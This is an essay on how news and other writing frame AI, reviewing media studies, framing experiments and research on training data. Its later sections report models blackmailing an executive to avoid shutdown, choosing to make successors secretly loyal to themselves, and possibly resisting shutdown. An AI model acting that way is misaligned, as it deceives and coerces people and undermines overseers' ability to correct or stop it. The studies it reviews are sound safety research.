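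In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) found that North American newspapers are gloomier than those elsewhere about most subjects, so their gloomier coverage of AI may not mean that Americans and Indians had different ideas of it. They compared 8,924 articles about AI from 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East with 4,000 articles about other subjects. They estimated that a North American article about AI had a 33 per cent chance of being negative, against 13 to 15 per cent elsewhere. For other subjects, the North American figure was higher, at 41 per cent, against 15 to 25 per cent elsewhere.

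They also had language models extract a moral from each article about AI. North American articles were 15 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral, and adjusting for tone reduced the gap to 5 points. That adjustment may overcorrect, since an article may be negative because its author is worried about AI. The comparison with other news is better evidence. All the outlets publish in English, so neither result shows much about what most people in China read.

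Countries also differ in which AI risks their news outlets cover. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that social, economic and environmental risks got the most attention overall, but much less in Indian and Israeli outlets than in American, British, South African or Australian ones. Risks in how people interact with AI, which include much of what mediation theorists study, got less attention.

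### Hype, warnings and the companies

Bareis argues that excitement and fear worked together. He looks for recurring metaphors in the websites of six chatbots, public statements by 17 prominent figures (including Sam Altman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari), and 86 New York Times articles published between November 2022 and August 2024. He finds that these metaphors form a four-part story. First, the chatbot seems to know everything. Then it turns uncanny, as when Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the reporter Kevin Roose to leave his wife. Next, large technology companies fight an "arms race" over it, and finally it may save or destroy humanity.

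The final part draws mainly on two statements from 2023. In March, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to pause the training of the most powerful systems for six months, but none of them did. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a sentence that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Bareis thinks such warnings helped the companies by implying that their products were extraordinarily powerful. The warnings also drew attention away from who owned the data and the infrastructure.

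*Ask Me Anything* shows clearly how these images fit together, but it cannot show how common they were, because Bareis chose articles about what chatbots can do, which are the most likely to contain wonder and dread. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that João Magalhães and Rik Smit also read the New York Times, along with a Dutch and a Brazilian newspaper, from June 2020 to September 2023. They found less hype than critics had claimed, and much conflict among governments, companies, experts and citizens. Like Bareis, though, they found that journalists treated AI as unavoidable even when they were unsure where it would lead. Magalhães thinks this served the large technology companies.

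Many of the people who warn about catastrophe do not sell chatbots. Yoshua Bengio is an academic, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. They and others base their warnings on measured gains in AI capabilities and on experiments in which models behaved in ways their developers had not intended. Bareis points to real financial ties among some of the 17 figures and the organisations that issue warnings. Such ties are a reason to check an argument carefully, but they do not refute it. Following his advice to challenge a speaker's standing instead of the claim's plausibility would lead people to dismiss true warnings along with false ones.

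One of Bareis's own examples also complicates his thesis. The Center for AI Safety helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests and made large developers legally liable for certain harms. Big technology companies lobbied against it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. If the warnings mainly served the companies, it is odd that the companies fought a law based on those warnings. Bareis could reply that a company may benefit from seeming powerful and still oppose being liable. That is plausible, but it would mean the warnings served the companies only as long as nobody acted on them.

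Bareis's account of what language models cannot do is out of date. He writes that their failures with facts and logic are unsurprising because they are not designed for either. Chatbots can now search the web, and one of OpenAI's models has disproved a conjecture by Erdős. This matters for his thesis because he defines hype partly by its implausibility. In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that she expected AI to approach human reasoning the following year, and scientists accused her of hype. Over the next year AI systems solved problems that had defeated mathematicians, and her remark now looks more like a reasonable forecast. "Ask me anything" was still an exaggeration when OpenAI wrote it, because the ChatGPT of early 2023 could not do what later versions can.

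### Tool, assistant, agent and other descriptions

By 2025 the argument was increasingly about what kind of thing AI is. Margaryan distinguishes three frames for AI (competitor, collaborator and tool) and defends the third. She argues that an agent acts with forethought and intention and can reflect on what it does, and that machines cannot do these things. She is answering Harari, who said that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent" because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself.

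Someone could call the tenant's program an agent, as software companies do, and still agree with Margaryan that it has no intentions. Her preferred word, "tool", has a weakness too, because the program found a tribunal form while the tenant was having dinner, and tools don't usually work without someone using them.

In 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor described AI as "normal technology". They compare it to electricity, which had large effects but took decades to spread and remained under human control. At the other extreme, some describe AI as humanity's successor and expect machines to displace people. Margaryan associates this expectation with transhumanists, who want technology to take humans beyond their present limits. The open letter of March 2023 treated the same prospect as a danger and asked whether to build minds that might "replace us".

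Each description suggests a different response when something goes wrong. Suppose the tenant's agent emails her landlord a false claim about the damp:

| Frame | Who uses it | What it suggests about the false email |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Margaryan | The tenant is responsible, as she would be for a letter she had typed |
| Assistant | OpenAI and Microsoft, for their chatbots | The tenant should have checked the work before it went out |
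| Agent | Harari, as a warning; software companies, as a product name | Somebody has to limit what the program may do unsupervised |
| Author | People who would list an AI system as co-author of a proof | The program wrote it, though a person may have to answer for it |
| Normal technology | Narayanan and Kapoor | Existing law and ordinary safety rules can deal with it |
| Successor | Some transhumanists in hope, the open letter in fear | One email matters little compared with who will be in control later |

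Most people probably use several of these frames. For example, an office manager may call the same program an assistant when buying it and a tool when it makes a mistake.

### Whether one frame won

The first premise of the early-framing argument is that one frame comes to dominate. The best candidate is the idea that generative AI is hugely important and here to stay. Graves-Sandriman found that 63.8 per cent of the British articles used words such as "revolution" and "breakthrough", more than used the language of any other frame, and that a third described AI as having become mainstream. Magalhães and Smit found the same sense of inevitability in three countries. People who warn of catastrophe also treat AI as important.

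People did not agree on what kind of thing generative AI is. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* drew on 18,032 articles from 15 outlets between 2022 and 2024. Of the articles centred on language models, 45.5 per cent presented the models as acting of their own accord, but only 8.8 per cent described them as having something like a mind, and none described them as having feelings. Some critics used unflattering human terms, calling chatbots "bullshitters".

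This evidence suggests that closure is incomplete. *Sociotechnical imaginaries and public communication* likewise describes AI as a technology whose form and place in society people are still negotiating. The interface came closer to closure than the meaning did, because the major companies all offered a text box for requests. But people can accept the text box and still disagree about what is answering them, just as they once accepted the telephone while disagreeing about its use for gossip.

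### Law and investment

Bareis gives the most direct evidence for the third premise, that beliefs and uses steer investment, design and law. In September 2023, von der Leyen quoted the Center for AI Safety's phrase about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament. Bengio, who had signed both statements, testified to the US Senate that year. In 2024 he became one of the experts in charge of drafting the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

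This shows that the frame reached people with power, but it is weaker evidence that the frame changed their decisions. The Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and it might have asked a leading computer scientist for help regardless of the press coverage. In California, the catastrophe frame shaped a bill that failed.

Italy is a clearer case of law changing a product. In 2023 it banned ChatGPT for about a month, until OpenAI made changes to protect privacy. The ban was based on data protection, where Europe already had strict rules, and not on the idea that AI threatens humanity. A frame may influence law more when an existing statute lets officials act on it.

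The evidence on investment is thinner, and Bareis says he did not examine financial data. The New York Times often described an arms race, but Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the paper he was sometimes concerned when people used the word "race". Hinton gave a simpler explanation for the rush, that Google could not let Bing replace its search engine. With that much revenue at stake, Google would probably have responded however the press described the competition. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare the dates of investment decisions with changes in coverage, user numbers and the quality of rival products.

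### What is now costly to reverse

The fourth premise is that the resulting commitments are hard to undo. Some plainly are, because data centres, new courses and the staff to teach them are expensive. Articles in the study by Sun and colleagues report a 350,000-square-foot computing building at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, a large online master's degree in AI at the University of Texas at Austin and a machine-learning degree at Brigham Young University.

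These commitments tie people to having a lot of AI, but hardly to any one description of it. A data centre can run a companion, a search engine or an agent, and a graduate in machine learning can work on any of them, so calling the program a tool instead of an assistant would not put the data centres out of use. Habits are more closely tied to a particular description, as OpenAI learned when users protested at the loss of GPT-4o, but the company could still change what it offered.

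Such spending could therefore lock in only one frame, the belief that AI is inevitable. If universities and employers expect everyone to use AI, they prepare for it, which makes it harder for anyone to do without AI. But the belief may also have been correct from the start, because people found the programs useful. Comparing institutions that committed early with similar ones that waited would help tell these explanations apart, especially if some of those that waited later did well without AI.

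### From chatbots to agents

Companies launched generative AI as a conversation partner that answers questions, but this framing did not fix how the technology developed. By late 2026 the same models were also carrying out long tasks on their own, and companies were selling them as agents. This change did not require replacing the data centres.

Nearly half of the articles on language models from 2022 to 2024 already presented them as acting, which a defender of the argument could take as evidence that the frame of an agent came first. But much of this was ordinary shorthand, as in "ChatGPT wrote a poem", and writing a poem in a chat window is very different from emailing a landlord. The chat window has had a more modest lasting effect. Many people still give an agent its task by typing into a box, as if asking a person for a favour, and may expect it to handle the task as a person would.

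The simplest rival explanation is that companies began to promote agents once models could finish longer tasks. It probably explains more of the change than the launch frame does, although nobody has carefully compared when the advertising appeared with when the models improved.

But news frames did not simply follow capability either. Couaran, Pathania and Nair (2026), in *Framing Generative AI Governance in Online News*, tracked six frames in 1.1 million articles from November 2022 to June 2026. Regulation was the leading frame in 41 of the 44 months, but this means little because they selected articles that mentioned governance. Their monthly measure of risk and safety peaked in October 2023, just before an international summit on AI safety in Britain. In the first half of 2026 it averaged about half its 2024 level, while the measure of innovation and opportunity fell by only about an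 eighth. Over the same period, models became far more capable and began to act on people's behalf. If coverage had followed capability alone, articles about risk should have become more common.

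## What framing does to beliefs, to use and to the models themselves

News coverage of AI can affect how the technology develops only if it changes what someone believes or does. Since 2022, several teams have tested whether it does by randomly assigning people different descriptions of AI.

People may meet a frame in an article that says a model "thinks", or when a teacher or help page tells them what a chatbot is for just before they first open it. The chatbot's own wording may also suggest what it is, as when it writes "I'm so sorry you're going through this". Researchers need to test these cases separately, because users may have forgotten the article by the time they open the chatbot, but they see its wording in every reply. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguish between making a system seem human through description and doing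 so through design.

### Five packets of reading

Hou, Hao and colleagues ran the most careful test of wording in articles, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). Between January and May 2026, they recruited people in the United States who had no background in computer science and gave each person one of five packets of three articles. Two packets explained large language models, and two explained recommendation systems, the software that suggests films on Netflix or products on Amazon. The two packets on each technology had the same content, but only one used human-like wording. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The fifth packet warned of danger, and included a New York Times article about Geoffrey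 Hinton leaving Google and a report from Anthropic about a model that threatened to reveal an executive's affair.

Participants answered questions before and after reading. They ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for various harms. They also said whether humans might lose control of AI, whether it would replace doctors and teachers, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. They wrote a short description of a conversation with a chatbot, so the researchers could see whether participants had picked up the human-like wording. Hou and colleagues excluded people who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right, which left 815 of 900 responses.

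Human-like wording made little or no difference. With results for the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other, a question about whether AI would match human teachers. The evidence for language models alone was less decisive. It favoured no effect on seven measures, was inconclusive on five, and weakly favoured an effect on the question about teachers.

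The danger packet clearly lowered readers' opinion of AI's effect on society and their confidence in safety testing. It hardly changed their views on the responsibility of users and developers, or on AI replacing workers. The result was inconclusive for the belief that humans might lose control of AI, a central theme of the packet's articles. The articles seem to have changed readers' general attitude more than this specific belief, which they argued for.

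Only 97 people read the danger packet, and Hou and colleagues compared their answers before and after reading it, not with those of a control group. Answering questions about AI twice in an hour may itself change some answers. The questions about safety testing also differed before and after, which may explain part of the change in those answers. The question about society was the same both times, so that result is more reliable. A comparison with the readers of the other four packets would have removed much of the doubt.

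The danger packet contained different information from the others, while the human-like packets changed only the presentation. Both kinds of change count as framing under Entman's definition. If the results hold outside the experiment, the press's growing attention to danger after ChatGPT's launch probably mattered more than the habit of writing that a model "thinks".

### What the Bayes factors show

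An ordinary significance test cannot provide evidence that there is no effect, so Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For confidence in safety testing, the Bayes factor in favour of a change was 36.87, meaning that the answers were about 37 times as probable if the packet had changed opinions as if it had not. Someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now put the probability of a change at about 97 per cent (36.87 ÷ 37.87). For AI's effect on society, the factor in favour of a change was over 147,000. For the responsibility of users, it was 4.83 in favour of no change, so the same person should put the probability of no change at only about 83 per cent.

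In the writing task, readers of the danger packet described the chatbot in somewhat more human terms afterwards. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but the Bayes factor is only 2.671, and elsewhere in the same analysis they call a factor of 2.893 weak. Evidence of this strength would raise a person's confidence in the effect from 50 to 73 per cent.

A Bayes factor that favours "no effect" also depends on how big an effect the researchers expected. A tiny effect produces nearly the same data as none, so the Bayes factor can favour no effect even when a tiny one exists. Hou and colleagues repeated the analysis with expected effects half as large and one and a half times as large, and got generally similar results. These results make a substantial immediate effect unlikely but cannot exclude a very small one.

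Very small effects could matter if they add up. Suppose each article with human-like wording moved a reader by a fiftieth of a point on a five-point scale. An experiment with three articles and 815 people would almost certainly miss this, yet fifty such articles would move the reader by a whole point if the effects did not fade between articles. Testing this would require a study that followed readers for months.

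The experiment's date also weakens it as evidence against the early-framing argument. By 2026 the participants had lived with news about AI for years, and 89 per cent had used a chatbot. Reading a few pages without the word "think" could hardly undo all that. The argument is about people who have not yet made up their minds, and the United States had far more of them in the winter of 2022, so the null result is weak evidence of what the same wording did then.

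### Product pitches and labels

Two earlier experiments also found little overall effect. Inie and colleagues wrote short pitches for 16 invented products in eight pairs, such as two personal assistants or two kinds of drone. Each of the 954 participants saw one product in a pair described in human-like terms and the other in plainer terms, and chose the one they would trust more or expect to work better. When people chose for their own use, they picked the human-like description 51 per cent of the time, not significantly different from chance. The researchers included Emily Bender, a prominent critic of human-like language about AI, so the team had no obvious reason to want this result.

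The wording did seem to matter for some products. People preferred human-like descriptions of personal assistants and of programs that recommend hobbies or investments. They preferred plain descriptions of drones in the first of two studies, but not in the second, which used a different kind of human-like wording. With so many comparisons, some differences will appear by chance. Many participants also explained that they distrusted both products and chose the one that could do less harm, so their choices don't show whether they would have used either.

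Dorsch and Deroy (2025), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, tested the effect of a single word by giving 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and asking them about driving with AI assistance. The word did not affect how much people blamed the AI when something went wrong, or how confident they would feel using it. But those who read about "trustworthy" AI were more likely to agree that the AI would be easy to learn to use and that it cares about people's well-being.

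The result for ease of use only just reached significance, and it was one of eight such questions. The result for well-being is firmer, but the guidelines had told these participants that trustworthy AI should care about ethical norms, so they may have been repeating what they had read. They were no more inclined to use the technology than the other group, but the early-framing argument requires framing to change whether people would drive a car as well as what they say about it.

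### Messages written for campaigns

The FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that advises campaigners on how to talk about social issues, found larger effects with messages designed to produce them. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports a survey of 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023, a period that includes the launch of ChatGPT. Some read a short message about AI for at least thirty seconds, and others read nothing. The published effects are mostly between 3 and 7 points on a 100-point scale.

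One message described AI as an "echo" of society's biases. Agreement that biased generative AI causes harm rose by 1.75 points, which was not a significant increase. When the message added that powerful people control AI and that AI echoes their interests, agreement rose by 6.5 points. Belief that AI does not need humans fell by 4 to 6 points after messages about the people who choose the data and check the results.

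These figures probably exaggerate the effect a message would have outside a survey. Someone who has just read that AI can reproduce bias and cause harm can repeat that when asked. The researchers tested 32 messages, each on several sets of questions, but published figures only for those that support their recommendations. They did not check a week later whether the effects had lasted.

The FrameWorks Institute advises campaigners to define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data, and then to add that it has no awareness or consciousness. In its focus groups, with 36 people in all, some participants had argued that AI might one day take over. When they heard that it was not conscious, they seemed reassured and began to talk about what people could do with it. The institute counts this as progress, because it wants people to discuss bias and regulation. But a frame can change people's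 beliefs without giving them a good reason, as it seems to have done here. A chess program does not need consciousness to beat its opponent, and whether people can control an AI system depends on what it does.

Framing can also change opinions about policy. In an online experiment on AI and energy use by the economist Abel Brodeur and colleagues, negative messages increased support for regulation and reduced support for government subsidies. It made little difference whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist. This experiment comes closest to showing how framing might influence the law.

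Outside an experiment, people also choose their own frames. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 57 AI professionals, some in 2021 and some in 2023, and analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. The professionals used frames to keep up with the news, explain their work to outsiders, decide who was responsible for AI's effects and weigh one goal against another. They disagreed over whether AI's abilities come from design or emerge from scale, whether it is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow its development. If people pick the frame that suits their purpose, a link between their frames and their beliefs does not show which came first.

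People's wider values do not determine their views of AI either. Flanders and Nungsari sorted their respondents into eleven groups by values and social position. The share who thought AI was good for humanity ranged only from 49 to 62 per cent across the groups, and most of the disagreement was between people in the same group. Framing could therefore influence these views, as could personal experience and much else.

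### Introductions and the chatbot's own voice

A description given just before use ought to have more effect than an article, because the user can act on it at once. In an experiment published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2023, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested this by telling participants that a chatbot had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives, then letting everyone talk to the same chatbot. People who believed that it cared found it more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job. The effect was stronger with a more sophisticated model than with a simple one. Trusting people may be more willing to believe that a chatbot cares, so the description may not explain all of the difference in how people judged it. Anthis and colleagues mention other researchers who introduced chatbots to users as a book, a dog, a toddler or a trained professional, to see how warm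 and competent people found them.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues also saw signs of a feedback loop, in which the conversation strengthened what the user already believed. Someone who expects warmth may write warmly and get a warm reply. Because a chatbot adapts to what the user types, its replies can support the description the user was given. This makes a wrong description of a chatbot harder to correct through use than a wrong description of most devices. A thermometer, for example, gives the same reading whatever its owner expects, so she can find out that she was wrong.

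The way a system talks can also lead users to see it differently from how its maker describes it. The users who protested at the loss of GPT-4o had evidently learned more from a year of its replies than from OpenAI's caution about emotional reliance. Controlled evidence is scarce, however, and Hou and colleagues point out that critics of human-like design have mostly not tested its effects.

An experiment could separate the effect of how a program is described from the effect of how it talks. Researchers would tell half the participants that the program is a tool and the other half that it is a companion. Within each half, some would get a version that says "I" and offers sympathy, and the rest would get one that answers in impersonal notes. If the description affected how people used the program on the first day but not after a month, while the program's voice still affected use after a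 month, the design would have overridden the description, as mediation theorists would expect.

### When writing about AI becomes training data

An article about AI can affect the technology directly by becoming part of the text that developers use to train a language model, whereas a newspaper article about bicycles in the 1880s could affect bicycles only through its readers. The training text includes novels about murderous computers, research papers on how AI might deceive people, and complaints about chatbots. A model that has learned from this text how AI systems usually behave might then behave the same way when somebody tells it that it is an AI. This is called self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what developers intended.

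Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training models that differed only in the text about AI they were trained on. Each model had 6.9 billion adjustable numbers, which is small by current standards, and learned from about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of text. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed the roughly 9 per cent of text that a list of terms flagged as being about AI. The other two learned from ordinary web text plus artificial documents, about 1 per cent of the total, that described AI systems behaving badly (for one model) or well (for the other) when the stakes were high.

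The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model has to design its own successor and can make it either follow the developers' goals or be secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The artificial documents covered situations like those in about two thirds of the scenarios. The researchers used the rest to test whether any effect would spread to situations the documents had not covered.

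| What the model learned from | Bad choices, covered scenarios | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary writing about AI appears to have made these models worse, since models trained without it chose better. Adding documents about good behaviour helped far more than removing text did. It cut bad choices from 45 to 9 per cent, and the improvement spread to scenarios the documents did not cover. Adding documents about bad behaviour had a small effect, raising bad choices to 51 per cent, and it did not spread. A model that answered at random would choose badly half the time, so the 9 per cent figure shows a strong preference for good actions, but the 51 per cent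 figure does not show a settled preference for bad ones.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training as assistants. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose badly in 9 per cent of the covered scenarios, against 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra documents about bad behaviour now did better than the ordinary one, possibly because a model exposed to a lot of bad behaviour can more easily learn to avoid it. But some of the harm lasted when the researchers added those documents only towards the end of the initial training.

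The experiment has limits. A choice between two written options shows what the model predicts an AI assistant would do, which may differ from what the model itself would do with access to someone's email. The researchers could not afford to train each model several times to see how much the results vary by chance. Commercial developers also use much more safety training, which might weaken the effect.

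The amount of text also matters. The artificial documents in the main part of the training came to five billion tokens, equivalent to about five million news articles of a thousand tokens each. That is about 17 times the number of articles on generative AI that the European Commission's research service counted. The press alone is therefore a minor influence by this route. Fiction, forums, technical papers and other writing about AI probably count for more.

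### Better stories for Claude

Anthropic has tried something similar with its commercial models. In 2025 it reported that its own and other companies' models sometimes resorted to blackmail in a fictional test. The test gives an AI agent access to a company's email, which shows that an executive plans to shut the agent down and is having an affair. Hou and colleagues put that report in their danger packet.

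Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for the cause. Anthropic's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, with hardly any examples of the model using tools. The researchers concluded that when the model acted as an agent in a dramatic situation, it fell back on what its initial training had led it to expect of an AI in such a story. As evidence, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

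They then tried several kinds of extra training:

- Documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how the model should act and why), combined with invented stories about admirable AI systems, cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. The stories were not about blackmail.
- About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations like those in the tests cut bad behaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.
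- Conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice brought the rate to about zero. They did so with three million tokens, a twenty-eighth of the text in the largest set of examples.

The advice is the most surprising of these, because the model never practised resisting anything. That model also did best on a broader audit of behaviour, which suggests that it had learned more than how to pass the test. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. But the tests cover only a few invented situations, and Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why some kinds of text work better than others. They worked mainly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, so larger ones might respond differently.

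Kutasov and colleagues think the model "most likely" got its bad expectations from science fiction. The press made the claim firmer, as in Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). Someone who saw only the headline might blame novelists, but the researchers also blamed gaps in Anthropic's own safety training. Their experiments cannot show that fiction was the source, because good stories might have helped no matter where the model picked up the behaviour. To find out, someone would have to train a large model without the fiction. Tice and colleagues came closest by training a small model without most writing about AI, but they removed news and research along with the novels.

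Old text stays on the web, so a model trained in 2026 can still learn from a 1960 story about a treacherous computer. But early frames need not be permanent. Both teams greatly improved their models' behaviour with a modest amount of new text, and Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding it in the last tenth of the initial training. Changing what a model has learned about AI is therefore cheap compared with replacing a data centre, though only the developer can do it. Journalists and novelists may supply the descriptions, but the company decides which to keep, remove or outweigh.

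### The dispute over model welfare

On 8 October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban, effective 12 November, on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. According to Business Standard's report *Can AI 'feel' pain?*, the ban applies only in extreme cases and does not cover research, ordinary frustration or dark themes in fiction. Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning whether their treatment matters for their own sake. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. TechSpot reported in December that he had called protecting model welfare "very dangerous", on the grounds that models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control.

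The training experiments provide no evidence about whether models can suffer. They are relevant to how teaching models that their welfare matters might affect control, because Suleyman's warning depends on models acting on what they have learned about themselves. Both teams found that text about AI can change a model's behaviour, so developers have reason to take the warning seriously. However, neither team tested the effect of teaching a model that its interests count.

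Some of the stories that Kutasov and colleagues used portray AI characters with good "mental health", who set healthy boundaries, deal with self-criticism and stay calm in hard conversations. Models trained on these stories blackmailed less, which is some evidence against the idea that any talk of a model's inner life makes it dangerous. Suleyman could reply that a calm character differs from one who believes that others owe it protection. The researchers are unsure whether the psychological content helped, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AI would have worked.

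A direct test would need three sets of stories. In the first, an AI accepts being shut down with no mention of its welfare. In the second, people tell the AI that its welfare matters, and it still accepts being shut down. In the third, they tell it the same thing, but the story ends before it responds. Researchers could train a copy of one model on each set and compare how often the copies resist shutdown in new situations. If only the third copy resisted more than the others, the danger would come from leaving unclear what having welfare implies. If the second copy also resisted more than the first, Suleyman's case would be much stronger.

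Reports of Anthropic's ban and Suleyman's warning are now on the web, and developers may collect both for future training, even though the ban was written as a rule for users. A later model could learn from this dispute both that people think its welfare might matter and that a model with this belief will be hard to control.
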